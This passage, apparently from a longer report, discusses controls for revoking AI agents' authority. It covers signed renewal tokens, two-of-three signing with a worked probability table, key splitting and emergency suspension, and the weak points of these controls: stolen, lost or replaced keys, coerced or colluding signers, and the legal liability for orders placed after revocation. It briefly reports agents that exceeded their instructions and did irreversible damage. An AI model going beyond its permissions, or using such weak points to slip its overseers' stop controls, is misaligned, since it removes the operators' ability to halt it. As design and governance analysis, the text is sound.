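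Requiring staff to take over at the normal pace may be too strict. Operators will often bring in an agent because people can't keep up, and those operators would fail the drill from the first day. They could instead define a reduced service that people can maintain, such as paying wages and overdue bills, and test that. Zhang and colleagues have proposed their drill but not tried it, and the few agents built for grids so far run in simulators.

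The company can use the result when it sets the terms of renewal. If the staff can manage without the agent for three days, a refusal of up to three days is a credible threat. For a longer refusal, the issuer needs a substitute ready, such as a second agent from another developer, or the company will find a way around it.

### Issuers who abuse their veto, lose their key or act under threat

An issuer that can stop an agent can also misuse that power. A developer could refuse renewal to a customer that was about to switch to a competitor. An insurer could threaten to stop the agent on payday unless the company accepted a higher premium. A government could use its control over licences to pressure companies abroad. A dishonest issuer can demand more when a company depends more on its agent, and this same dependence makes an honest issuer hesitate to refuse renewal.

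Criminals might threaten the person who holds the signing key, or a government might order that person to sign. A coerced issuer may have to renew a dangerous agent's token or refuse to renew a harmless agent's token. The gateway can't detect the coercion because the signature or refusal is genuine.

Someone who steals the signing key can sign tokens for any agent until the gateways stop accepting that key. If the issuer loses its only copy, nobody can sign new tokens, and every agent stops within one token lifetime. Backup copies protect against loss, but each one could also be stolen.

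To recover from either, someone must install a new public key in every gateway. Anyone who can do that can overrule the issuer by installing their own key and signing whatever they like. If the company administers its own gateways, a regulator that issues its tokens has a veto only as long as the company leaves the regulator's key in place. The power to change keys therefore needs at least as much protection as the power to sign.

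### Two signatures out of three

The company can avoid relying on a single issuer by requiring signatures from more than one. For example, the company, its auditor and its insurer could each hold a key, and the gateway could accept a token only if it has valid signatures from at least two of them. Then no signer can renew a token or block renewal alone. If the auditor loses its key, the other two can keep the agent running while the auditor gets a new one.

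The benefit can be calculated. Suppose that each signer has a 5% chance of approving a renewal it should refuse, whether through error, theft or threats. Each also has a 5% chance of not signing a renewal it should approve, perhaps because of a lost key or a dispute. If the signers' failures are independent, the chance that at least two of three fail together is

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.7%

| Signatures required | Chance of a wrongful renewal | Chance of a wrongful refusal |
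|---|---|---|
| The only signer | 5% | 5% |
| Any one of three | 14.3% | 0.01% |
| Any two of three | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| All three | 0.01% | 14.3% |

Requiring all three signatures protects best against a dangerous renewal, but it lets any signer block renewal. Requiring two makes both dangerous renewals and wrongful refusals less likely than with one signer. If the insurer refuses everything during an argument over premiums, however, the company and the auditor must both sign, and the chance of a wrongful refusal rises to almost 10%, which is worse than with one reliable signer. The company would therefore need a way to replace such an insurer.

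These figures assume that the signers decide independently. If the auditor signs whatever the company signs because it fears losing the contract, the company in effect holds two keys and can renew by itself, and the chance of a wrongful renewal returns to 5%. Signers who rely on the same evidence can also make the same mistake. If three agencies had relied on what Cruise told the DMV on 3 October, all of them could have renewed its permits in good faith.

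Another way to require two signers is to split one key among several, so that any two can recover it. The key can be pictured as the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, with each signer receiving one point on the line. If the key is 7 and the line rises by 4 at each step, the company gets 11, the auditor 15 and the insurer 19. The auditor and the insurer can together work out that the line rises by 4 and count back two steps from 15 to reach 7. The auditor alone can't, because a line through one point may cross the axis anywhere. Real systems use very large numbers and a form of arithmetic that wraps around, so that one point reveals nothing about the key.

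The gateway then needs only one public key. But if the signers rebuild the private key on one computer, whoever controls that computer can copy the key and sign alone from then on. Some signature schemes avoid this by having each signer produce part of the signature without assembling the key. For most companies, separate keys are simpler, and their signatures show who approved each renewal.

The rule for stopping an agent can differ from the rule for renewing its token. Waiting for two signers could take too long if the agent is sending money to a thief. The company might let any one signer suspend the agent for 24 hours and require a second signature to extend the suspension. A signer could abuse this power by suspending the agent again every day, so the rules would also have to limit how often one signer may act alone.

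Requiring two signatures would suit an agent's weekly approval better than the hourly tokens that software issues under that approval. Between approvals, the company would rely on the software and the emergency suspension.

### Appeals against a refusal

An operator needs a way to challenge a mistaken or malicious refusal. According to *Cruise Shuts Down Self-Driving Cars Due to California Safety Concerns*, Cruise had five days to appeal its suspension. Under the July regulation, companies can take the AI Office's decisions to the EU's Court of Justice and have a right to see the evidence in the Office's file, except for confidential information and internal documents.

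A hearing over a single hourly token makes no sense because the token would expire long before anyone reviewed the case. An appeal is more useful against the decision behind a series of refusals, such as an auditor's judgement that the agent can't recognise forged invoices.

The rules must also settle what the agent may do while an appeal is pending. If an appeal automatically restored the agent's authority, the operator of a dangerous agent could keep it running for months by appealing every decision. If the agent stays off, a mistaken refusal could ruin the operator before the appeal is heard. One possible compromise, like the permit that Cruise kept, is to leave the agent a narrower authority that the disputed evidence doesn't affect. The invoice agent, for example, could keep preparing payments for people to send.

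To appeal effectively, the operator needs to know why the issuer refused. To keep those reasons from an attacker who controls the agent, the issuer might give them in full only to named people at the company.

### What revocation changes in law

A revoked token stops the invoice agent at the gateway, but it doesn't settle who must pay if something gets through. Suppose the company revokes the agent's authority at 10:15, but an isolated gateway lets it order €5,000 of stationery at 10:20. The supplier, unaware of the revocation, ships the goods.

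When the agent is human, many legal systems protect a supplier in this position. A company that dismisses its buyer may still have to honour the buyer's later orders if the supplier reasonably believed that the buyer still had authority. A court might apply the same reasoning to software, or treat the software's order as the company's own act. Companies have had little success blaming the software. Blycha and colleagues cite a 2024 Canadian case in which a tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements.

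A valid token can show that a system allowed an agent to act, but not who is legally responsible for the agent or whether the person who granted the permission had the right to do so. Blycha and colleagues propose registering each agent as a legal object tied to an identified person or company, with machine-readable legal terms that software checks before the agent acts. They argue that a legal and economic system that includes autonomous machines can't work without such infrastructure. This is a strong claim, given that they still list practical testing of the architecture as an open question.

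Blycha and colleagues' argument about directors' duties doesn't depend on the architecture. In published incidents, agents have exceeded their instructions and done irreversible damage, so a director should foresee such harm. They conclude that a responsible director couldn't approve such an agent without measures to limit and revoke its authority. If courts agree, a company that made itself unable to stop its agent might be liable for that choice as well as for the damage.

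*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes a new kind of company, the "A-corp", which people would own and AI systems would run. Every act on the A-corp's behalf would need a digital certificate identifying the company, and an act without one would have no legal effect. The AI system in charge could pass limited permissions to others, and the courts could trace every valid act to the human owners.

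Under such a rule, the supplier would bear the risk of dealing with an agent that had no valid certificate, so it would check before shipping the goods. The rule would thus give outsiders a reason to enforce the limits on the agent's authority. But the supplier would need a reliable way to learn of revocations, and the law would have to say when a revocation takes effect. If it takes effect at 10:15, when the company records it, a supplier that checked an outdated list at 10:20 would lose its money through no fault of its own. If it takes effect only once suppliers can see it, the company remains bound by whatever the agent agrees to in the meantime.

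Declaring an act void doesn't reverse its consequences either. If the agent had sent €5,000 to a thief at 10:20, the company might have a legal right to recover the money but not know where the thief was.
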